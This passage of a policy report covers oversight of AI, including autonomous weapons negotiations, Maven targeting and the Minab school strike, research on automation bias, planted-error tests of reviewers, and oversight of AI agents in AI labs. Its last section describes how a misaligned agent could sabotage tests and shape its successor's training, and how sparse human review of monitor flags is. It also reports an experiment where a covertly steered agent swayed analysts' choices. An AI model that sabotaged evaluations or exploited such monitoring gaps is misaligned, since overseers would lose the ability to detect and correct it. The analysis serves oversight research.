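Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and on 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing them. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that a group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Only after that will states decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The convention's 128 members act by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

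The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law governs autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

The wording became much weaker during the week. A clear majority backed an initial proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, delegates were considering a text under which states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

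Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules. Since 2021 it has proposed banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and limiting the targets, duration, area and scale of use for the rest. In August the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding instrument should contain.

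The experts may still produce a useful text, but Russia and the United States can each stop it from becoming binding. Løvold concludes that states that want a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. The treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 were made this way, and the United States, Russia and China stayed out of both. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind these three, though it might make it harder for them to operate alongside allies who had signed.

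### Maven in the war on Iran

UN guidance defines autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does. A treaty based on that definition would probably not cover Palantir's Maven Smart System, the main US targeting software, because Maven makes recommendations and a human still orders each strike.

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other data on one map, where AI models mark possible targets with a yellow box. An operator selects a target, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack on the same screen. Officers previously moved this information between eight or nine systems by hand. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven had a targeting cell of roughly 20 people that matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the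 2003 Iraq war.

Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, this was ten times what was possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about one every four minutes.

These figures do not measure how long anyone spent on a target, since many people work at once and analysts had prepared many targets in advance. But they can be used to estimate how far review time would fall if an army used the software to save staff. Suppose reviewers work 12 hours each on 1,000 targets. With 2,000 reviewers, the army can spend 24 working hours on each target. With 20, it can spend about 14 minutes, even if only one person reviews each target.

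CSIS considers that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing analytical rigour. The exercises are good evidence of speed but weaker evidence of rigour, because an exercise cannot reveal that a real building was a school. Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, quoted by Klare, fears that automation bias could make approval "a mere formality". Former officials quoted in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) said that the systems largely worked as programmed, but that the humans may have been unable to keep up.

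### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to KEYT, a Californian broadcaster. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 deaths. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) cites an unnamed US official who said a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault. In April, the military's investigators submitted their findings to Central Command, which ran the campaign. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

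According to most accounts, the US military relied on outdated intelligence. The building had been part of a Revolutionary Guard base before it became a school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019. The analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets, partly because their computer systems did not exchange data.

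AI's part in the strike is disputed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus believes that AI helped with the targeting but a human made the final decision. In Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), former officials and others familiar with the campaign instead blamed human analysts. They said the base had probably been on a list of fixed targets, reviewed by military lawyers, that Central Command had built up over decades.

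Both accounts could be true, since Maven may have recommended a site that humans had wrongly classified years earlier. Reports also differ on what Anthropic's model Claude did inside Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents.

*UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the UN mission's finding of reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission rejected the idea that a missile meant for the neighbouring base had gone astray and hit the school. This does not mean that anyone knew the building was a school, because a missile crew can hit the building it chose and still be wrong about who is inside.

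Minab is weaker evidence about speed than many critics assume. The mistake had been in the records for years, and a slow reviewer with the same records would probably have missed it too. According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers would normally have rechecked the target in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. But without comparing new satellite images with old ones, they would have had little reason to doubt it. Human approval adds little protection if the human sees only the information that produced the recommendation. Speed makes this worse by leaving less time to look for other information. An internet search would have been enough to find the mistake, since Iranian business listings included the school.

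The US military had also reduced the number of people whose job was to look for civilians. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. It also lowered the rank at which officers could authorise lethal force. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year, although nobody can test this for Minab.

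Central Command has since tightened its procedures and uses more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) calls for a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. Such a rule would have been useful after Minab, because one outdated record suggests there may be others. The pause would need to be narrow, because an enemy could gain from endangering civilians if it stopped all strikes. Suspending only strikes on targets with equally old intelligence would disrupt military operations much less.

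### Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon

Before the war, the Pentagon and Anthropic had argued over who should set the limits on military AI. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and the Pentagon gave it a new contract in July 2025. Anthropic's terms of service restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to CSIS, the Pentagon wanted to remove these restrictions in renegotiations and allow "any lawful use", but Anthropic refused.

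The Pentagon responded by labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, which requires all Pentagon vendors to remove Claude from products they use in that work. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court, with mixed results by about June 2026. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have meanwhile agreed to provide their models on classified networks.

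The Pentagon has a reasonable objection to company limits. Voters can remove a government that sets military policy badly but not a company's board, and a supplier could in principle withdraw a system in the middle of a war. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit because so little law addresses AI. A developer may also know better than its customer how often its model fails, and Anthropic argued that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons.

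Contract limits also restrict less than the dispute might suggest. The Pentagon reportedly used Claude through Maven in the Iran war. A restriction on fully autonomous weapons would have allowed this, because humans ordered the strikes. The attack on the school could still have gone ahead if the Pentagon had accepted all of Anthropic's terms. And a government that dislikes one supplier's limits can turn to another. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official responsible for its technology, said the department would never again depend on a single model.

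### Approval by Congress in advance

One proposal would have Congress, rather than the contractor or the Pentagon, decide whether to allow certain high-risk government uses of AI. These uses might include autonomous weapons that target people, AI in nuclear warning and mass surveillance. An agency would have to describe the use, its limits and its test results, and it could not begin until Congress had passed a law permitting the use.

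The advantage of requiring advance approval is that a use would remain prohibited if Congress did nothing. For large arms sales, by contrast, the president notifies Congress, and the sale proceeds unless both houses pass a resolution against it, which the president can veto. Congress has never stopped a sale this way. Advance approval would also provide the democratic authorisation that Stone and Mittelstadt look for when a machine acquires new power over people.

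Advance approval has practical difficulties. Congress could not vote on every software update, so it would have to approve a type of use and set conditions. Members would need to see classified test results. A deadlocked Congress might block a system that would protect civilians, and a loosely worded approval can last much longer than anyone intended. For example, presidents still relied on the 2001 authorisation to use force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks two decades after it passed. An expiry date of two or three years would reduce that risk.

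The list of covered uses would matter most. If it included only weapons that fire without human approval, Maven would not need permission. If it also included software that recommends targets, Congress could require recent images of each fixed target or a minimum number of reviewers for every hundred strikes.

### The military case against limits

Commanders value AI mainly for its speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026 that it helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Klare reports that US officers see an advantage in choosing new targets quickly, because it leaves Iranian forces no time to recover. A missile launcher that will drive away in ten minutes may kill people if nobody attacks it before then.

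This argument is strong for moving targets and incoming missiles but weak for buildings. The school in Minab had been standing in the same place for years, and a few more hours of checking would have done the campaign little harm. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, likewise argues that air power failed against Iran even with the help of AI. The 13,000 targets were not enough to produce the result the White House wanted, but this does not prove that speed was useless, since a slower campaign might have gone worse.

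A second argument is that a country that accepts limits will fight at a disadvantage, because its enemy may accept none. Russia's conduct in Geneva makes this a serious concern, and similar competitive pressure affects civilian AI. But the disadvantage depends on the limit. If a drone must wait for a human signal, an enemy can defeat it by jamming the signal. Requiring officers to check that a building is still a barracks gives the enemy almost no advantage, because hitting a building that has become a school would not destroy a barracks.

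AI may also make attacks more precise. Albergotti argues that AI could probably have avoided the Minab error, because it can process far more information than human analysts. He compares autonomous weapons to self-driving cars, which occasionally cause terrible accidents but have far fewer fatal ones overall than human drivers. But he acknowledges that automation also increases the number of strikes. Suppose an air force used to hit 100 targets a day and 2% were mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but raises the number of strikes tenfold, the daily mistakes rise from 2 to 10. Civilians would be safer only if the extra strikes shortened the war enough to offset the additional mistakes.

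An army could get much of the gain in precision without giving AI any authority to attack. It could let software block a strike but never order one, the reverse of the insurance rules that let software approve treatment but not refuse it. If a new image showed a playground, the software would take the target off the list until an officer had examined it. An enemy might then paint a playground on the roof of a barracks, so officers would need the power to restore a target and would have to record their reasons.

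## Does a human sign-off make it a human decision?

Most legal limits on AI depend on a person checking what the software proposes. Some laws treat a signature as insufficient. Colorado presumes that a score influenced anyone who saw it before deciding, and California's SB 947 requires a reviewer to corroborate some proposed dismissals. But even these laws rely on reviewers to catch the software's mistakes if they have enough time, information and authority. In experiments, people often miss these mistakes, though reviewers have done well under conditions that an office could copy.

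### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties, like the others for high-risk systems, will apply from December 2027 in areas such as hiring and credit.

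Article 14 does not generally require anyone to look at each output. An employer could let software rank 5,000 applicants and still comply if a trained manager monitors the rankings and can switch the software off. The article also sets no minimum share of mistakes that an overseer must catch. A developer can easily prove that a stop button works, but would find it much harder to prove that the overseer will press it in time.

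The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a railway station with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement where it would be disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, which are the most likely users of such software. The Act's preamble allows one of the two people to be the system's operator.

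The word "separately" matters a good deal. Suppose each verifier confirms 30% of false matches. If they work independently, both will confirm 9% of them. If the second sees the first's confirmation and therefore drops half the objections they would otherwise have made, both will confirm 19.5%.

Two verifiers can make the same mistake because they rely on the same evidence. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a shop's security video. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on that video had picked Williams out of a set of photos, which seemed to confirm the match.

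### How a check becomes a formality

Automation bias can lead people to overlook a problem that the system missed, or to follow bad advice. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues had students fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer that usually warned them of problems. Students with the computer missed 41% of the problems it didn't warn them about, compared with 3% for students who had only the instruments.

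Rubber-stamping can occur without automation bias. An official with two hundred refusal letters to approve by Friday may distrust the program and still have no time to check its decisions. The office needs to know which problem it has, because training may help someone who trusts the program too much but won't give an overworked official more time.

In 2019 the technology policy scholar Ben Wagner used the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements that include a person mainly to rubber-stamp an otherwise automated process. The term describes how an organisation sets up the work, so it can apply even if every reviewer is conscientious. The European Data Protection Supervisor advises deployers to presume the system is acting on its own if staff rely heavily on its recommendations, and to design the oversight accordingly.

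A human sign-off also affects who takes the blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls human operators a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame for a failure, which protects the technological system and its makers.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, investigators found that Uber had not done enough to ensure the driver was paying attention. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver neglected the job, but Uber had designed it so that a person had to watch for hours in case of a rare emergency. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described this problem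 in 1983, observing that companies automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly.

A law that requires a signature can therefore weaken accountability if the person who signs had no real chance to prevent the mistake.

### Assumptions that often prove wrong

The EDPS's 2025 analysis describes mistaken assumptions about oversight, most of them illustrated by a case where the assumption failed. One is that overseers have the authority to change the result. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

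Formal authority to override a system may also be hard to use. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

Organisations also assume that a human will make up for a poor system. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe cancer treatments in some cases. Its makers expected doctors to catch these errors, but many lacked the time or the knowledge of the system to challenge it. Under Robodebt, staff who were supposed to review debt notices worked to targets that rewarded them for issuing more.

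Explaining a system's recommendation to the person reviewing it can make their decision worse, so an explanation is not a reliable safeguard by itself. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, sometimes with a recommendation from a machine-learning system. They chose less accurately when the recommendation was wrong and came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand. Other research that the EDPS cites found that explanations reduced over-reliance when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people had a financial incentive to get the answer right.

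### The evidence up to 2024

In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribed human oversight of government algorithms and compared them with existing research on how people use such tools. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argued that a promise of oversight can help an agency justify a flawed tool. He proposed that before adopting a tool, an agency should have to show evidence that its form of oversight works and get public approval.

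A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, humans working with AI outperformed humans alone but did worse than the better of the two working alone. That shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and was concentrated in tasks where people had to choose between options.

Whether people and AI did better together depended largely on which was better at the task alone. In one experiment, people identified fake hotel reviews correctly 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. In another, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. People who were better at the task than the AI seem to have been better at judging when to trust it. If so, human review will improve accuracy in fewer tasks as AI systems get better, although there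 may still be other reasons to require it.

Expertise only partly protects reviewers from following wrong AI suggestions. The European Data Protection Supervisor describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced group was right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figures were 82% and 46%. The study had no group without suggestions, so part of each gap may reflect help from the correct suggestions rather than harm from the wrong ones.

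The Transmitter reports on an older experiment that compared 50 professional mammography readers with and without a computer aid. The six most skilled readers detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used it. The article also describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listing prices of houses. Those prices influenced experienced estate agents as much as they influenced students, but most of the agents denied it.

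### Two recent trials

In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a study of whether professionals correct a biased system. According to the EDPS, it included experiments with 1,400 professionals on decisions in human resources and lending. Some participants saw no recommendations, while others saw recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias or from one that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put the company's interests before fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. A careful reviewer who mainly checks whether an applicant suits the company can therefore leave discrimination in place.

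In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied decisions that have more than one defensible answer. They asked 50 analysts with experience in estimating cause and effect to evaluate an advice programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the choices the analysts faced, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and whether to count every farm equally or weight farms by production.

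A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each choice, and the analysts did not know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), hidden instructions told the agent to argue honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its view.

On the four analytical choices, the analysts picked the agent's option 86% of the time. Without the agent's influence, the figure would have been about 50%. The result could mean that the agent settled 72% of the choices and the analysts made the other 28% independently, agreeing with the agent on half of those by chance.

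In 77% of the decisions, the agent indicated a preferred option before the analyst had taken a position. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts who had already taken a position changed it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed. That was 53 percentage points more often than when the agent agreed, according to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. Experience, education and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the effect.

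Afterwards, 52% of the analysts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A regulator reading these explanations would probably have concluded that the analysts decided independently. Written reasons are therefore weak evidence of human involvement unless the reviewer recorded them before seeing the system's output.

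Both options were reasonable each time, so the analysts were not making mistakes. The trial shows how much an agent can influence a decision that a human formally makes, but it doesn't measure how well humans catch errors.

The agent had less direct influence on whether the final recommendation was to expand the programme or end it. The estimated effect was 17 percentage points and could have been due to chance (p = 0.069). But the options the agent had favoured in the earlier steps alone correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A manager who scrutinised only the final recommendation would have missed most of the agent's influence.

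The trial had several limitations. It used one task with artificial data. The analysts were new to farming, and almost a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Most importantly, they had instructed the agent to take sides. But ordinary agents also favor some options over others. KIberblick reports that an agent without such instructions chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many offices used that agent, they could all make the same debatable choice, and each would regard it as its own.

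The AI may also have improved the work. 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without it, and median times of 65 and 90 minutes respectively. But only 11 people worked without AI, and the article notes that they chose to. They may have differed from the others in skill or motivation, so the comparison cannot show how much the AI helped. Even so, an office might reasonably accept less independence on questions of method in return for far fewer coding errors.

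### Reviewers who improved the outcome

Some of the best evidence for human review comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to show wrong scores for some children. In 2020, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

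A later study by Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the staff's decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The algorithm would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose families the county investigated. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9 points. This shows that the staff did not simply copy the scores, though it doesn't prove that their decisions were more accurate.

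The hotline staff had information that the algorithm lacked, because they had read or heard what the caller alleged. Overriding the score was also a normal part of their job. By contrast, the radiologists in the 2023 experiment had only the same image that the AI had supposedly assessed. The reviewers in the Minab case had only the same outdated records that had produced the target. A reviewer with separate information can notice a mistake even without understanding how the software works.

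Human judgement and AI can also work well together when the human decides first. A German study published in 2025 covered 463,094 women who had routine breast screening. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the software classified it as highly suspicious, a warning appeared and the radiologist looked again. Radiologists rejected most of these warnings, but the ones they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Among women whose radiologists used the software, screening found 6.7 cancers per thousand, compared with 5.7 among the others, without recalling more women for tests.

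The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not fully adjust for. The software also labelled many scans as normal before anyone read them. The study is good evidence that such a combination can work, but it does not show how much of the benefit came from judging first.

### Time, order and authority

Reviewers need enough time to disagree. An official who needs 12 minutes to read a benefit file properly can review 35 files in a seven-hour day. An office that assigns 210 a day allows two minutes for each. The EDPS cites aviation research which found that time pressure can worsen automation bias. But the analysts in the 2026 trial had about an hour and still mostly followed the agent, so more time does not guarantee independent judgement.

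A limit on caseloads is still a useful rule because an inspector can check it. But it would be expensive, since the office in this example would need six times as many reviewers unless software approved the straightforward claims.

An office can ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the system's output. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI recommendation, including having them decide first. These methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people liked them less.

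Recording a view first does not stop people from changing it, as the 2026 trial showed, and often they should change it, if the system has detected something they missed. But the record lets the office see how often its reviewers change their minds and whether the changes improve the decisions. The method suits a parole report or a job application but not a missile warning.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an agent does the technical work while the expert makes the important decisions. To bring practice closer to that assumption, the researchers suggest that agents ask for the expert's view first, or present the best case for each option. In the trial, the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. The remedy is plausible and would take little effort, but the researchers did not test it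 in the trial.

The Allegheny studies are the best support for giving reviewers information that the system did not use. A benefits office could phone the claimant, and an employer could talk to the worker's supervisor. These checks take time, so the office could require them only for decisions that would do serious harm if wrong.

Reviewers who have the authority to override a system may still fear the consequences if the system later turns out to have been right. An employer can reduce this fear by judging reviewers on the quality of their reasons instead of on each outcome. It can also require a short written reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing, so that agreeing doesn't take less work. The Joint Research Centre's results suggest that authority will not be enough if staff think the company wants the biased result. The company also has to tell them that correcting such results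 is part of their job.

The EDPS recommends a second reviewer for critical decisions. The two reviewers can work in parallel, without seeing each other's answers, or one can check the other's decision afterwards. Parallel review protects better against one reviewer influencing the other, but checking afterwards gives them more opportunity to discuss a difficult case.

### Why a low override rate proves nothing alone

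Auditors often look at how frequently reviewers override a system. The European Data Protection Supervisor mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the program's recommendation in 95% of cases. This could mean that the officers were approving recommendations without scrutiny, or that the program was usually right.

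Suppose two benefits offices each review 1,000 recommendations and override 2% of them.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations by the system | 20 | 150 |
| Wrong recommendations that reviewers overturned | 18 | 10 |
| Sound recommendations that reviewers overturned | 2 | 10 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 4 | 150 |

In Office A, reviewers caught 90% of the system's mistakes. In Office B, reviewers caught fewer than 7% and introduced as many new mistakes as they corrected, so review did not reduce the number of wrong decisions.

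A high override rate can be equally misleading. If a regulator required every office to override at least 5% of recommendations, reviewers could comply by overriding them at random.

Override rates are still useful for finding problems to investigate. If one official overrides 8% of recommendations and a colleague with similar files overrides none, a manager should ask why. A rate that falls steadily after a new system arrives may also be a warning, unless the system has improved. To interpret the rate, the office needs to estimate how many recommendations were wrong, for example by having experts re-decide a random sample of cases without seeing the original result.

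### Planting errors

An office can also test its reviewers by adding recommendations it knows are wrong to their normal queue. It records how many the reviewers catch and makes sure that none takes effect. In the housing example, the office could create a fictional claimant whose tax record includes wages from a job that has ended, and recommend refusing the claim because of those wages.

Airports already test screeners with a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of fictitious weapons into the X-ray images they see. According to the EDPS, the unpredictable images and immediate feedback help screeners stay alert and learn from their mistakes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points to a second precedent. US clinical laboratories must analyse samples whose results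 the tester knows but the laboratory does not, and they face sanctions if they do not take part.

Planted errors may help reviewers catch real mistakes, as well as measure their attention. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who review a very accurate system are in a similar position, because they rarely see a mistake. Planted errors give them more mistakes to find, though an office would need to plant many to make much difference.

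Reliably measuring how often reviewers catch errors requires planting a fair number of them. If reviewers catch 17 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 62% to 97%. If they catch 170 of 200, the range narrows to about 79% to 90%. A large agency can collect 200 results in a few months. A small employer that reviews 30 dismissals a year cannot, and would learn more from having an outsider re-examine every file.

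Tests with planted errors probably overstate how well reviewers do in normal work. Pistillo and colleagues note that reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. An office can also plant only the kinds of error it has thought of. In 2015, undercover testers got banned items past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although the screeners had been tested for years with images of threats projected onto their X-ray screens. Those images test only how well someone reads an X-ray, while the undercover testers challenged the whole checkpoint, including body searches.

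Apollo Research has planted flaws to test the automated monitors that AI companies use. Pistillo and colleagues say that nobody has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind those monitors. They propose that companies report how many deliberately flawed proposals their staff reject when making decisions reserved for humans.

Legislators could extend this idea by requiring benefits offices, insurers and large employers to run such tests, publish the share of errors that reviewers caught, and suspend a system if the share fell below a set level. The level should depend on the harm, since missing one wrongful eviction in ten is worse than missing one wrong parking fine in ten. The law should also make the organisation responsible for poor results. If the organisation disciplines the reviewer who missed the planted error but still assigns 210 files a day to that job, the next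 reviewer will probably miss such errors too.

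## What may AI agents decide inside the companies that build them?

AI companies use agents to write code, run experiments and test models as they develop their next AI systems. Most of the laws described so far do not cover this work, because an agent that edits a training program is not deciding about a job applicant, a patient or a target. The company both develops and deploys the agent, so no outside customer checks what the agent does. Yet a flaw introduced during training can later affect everyone who uses the model.

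Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. If this went far enough, an AI system could design and develop its own successor without people, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic says it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

In an Apollo Research report, Pistillo and colleagues warn that a company might unknowingly hand this work to a misaligned agent, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Such an agent could influence its successor's training and sabotage the tests that would reveal the problem. The successor might then do the same with greater ability, which they argue would make loss of control more likely. Better tests would reduce the danger, but standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained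 to be misaligned.

### Work, review and decisions

Pistillo and colleagues separate three things that a company can hand over to agents: work, review and decisions. Work includes writing research code and preparing training data. Review means watching other agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their output. Decisions include setting research direction and authorising steps that would have severe or hard-to-reverse consequences if they were wrong.

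Suppose one agent writes a program that filters training data, a second agent checks the program, and a researcher decides whether to use it. The company has given the programming and review to agents but kept the decision. But if the researcher reads only the second agent's one-page summary, the agents have much of the real authority.

Companies have gone furthest in handing over work to AI agents. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged into the company's codebase. In the same month, OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 5.7 working days of agent effort for each day of human work. These figures measure the quantity of work and are weak evidence of who is in charge, because a researcher can make the most important choice in a project without writing any code.

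### The six automation levels

The research organisation Epoch AI has proposed a scale that better describes how much authority AI has. It runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI does the task without people. The example in the table is an investigation into why a new model has become worse at arithmetic.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **AL0** | Nothing | A researcher investigates alone |
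| **AL1 and AL2** | Assists | It explains an error message or writes a short test |
| **AL3** | Collaborates: does large parts under close human direction | It runs the tests a researcher chooses, and the researcher puts the results together |
| **AL4** | Leads: does most of the task from a general request | It finds the cause and proposes a repair, which a researcher approves |
| **AL5** | Works fully autonomously | It notices the problem and repairs it without approval |

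Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company published the figure with three measurements of the pace of AI development. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work it measured was at AL5.

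A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, some nested within others. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude grader assigned the levels. Using the same grader each time makes trends easier to follow, but Claude was rating its own contribution. Human researchers could check a random sample of the ratings.

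The overall share of tasks that AI leads can also hide work with almost no human involvement. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. AI might lead two or three tasks in every line, with people closely involved in all of them, or it might lead every task in two lines and six tasks elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report the level for each category of task and to identify any line of research in which AI leads every task.

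### How much agent activity people review

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. People cannot watch them all, so other AI systems do most of the monitoring. According to IT之家, one monitor checks actions before agents carry them out. That month it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. A second monitor reads records of completed work and flags about 100,000 a week, and about 50 of those go to a human reviewer.

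Pistillo and colleagues use these figures to estimate what share of all activity people review. The second monitor flags one or two records in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million records a week. Fifty reviews would cover one record in every one to two million. This estimate applies only to Anthropic's most-used internal platform. For OpenAI, they infer that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' work went to further review.

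These shares cover only dedicated safety review. Engineers also read code as part of their ordinary work, and The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. A low share may also be reasonable if the monitor reliably ranks the worst cases first. But if 200 of the 100,000 records flagged in one week showed serious misbehaviour, fifty human reviews could cover at most a quarter of them, even with perfect ranking. Reviewers would also miss every case the monitor failed to flag, and a monitor built on a similar model may have the same blind spots as the agents it watches, which is another form of correlated error.

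Review also takes time. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but 2.5 hours passed before anyone stopped the run. A sudden increase in flags would cause longer delays. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take almost two years to clear. A company would presumably bring in more staff in an emergency, but the new reviewers would need to understand the work.

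### Which decisions people could reserve

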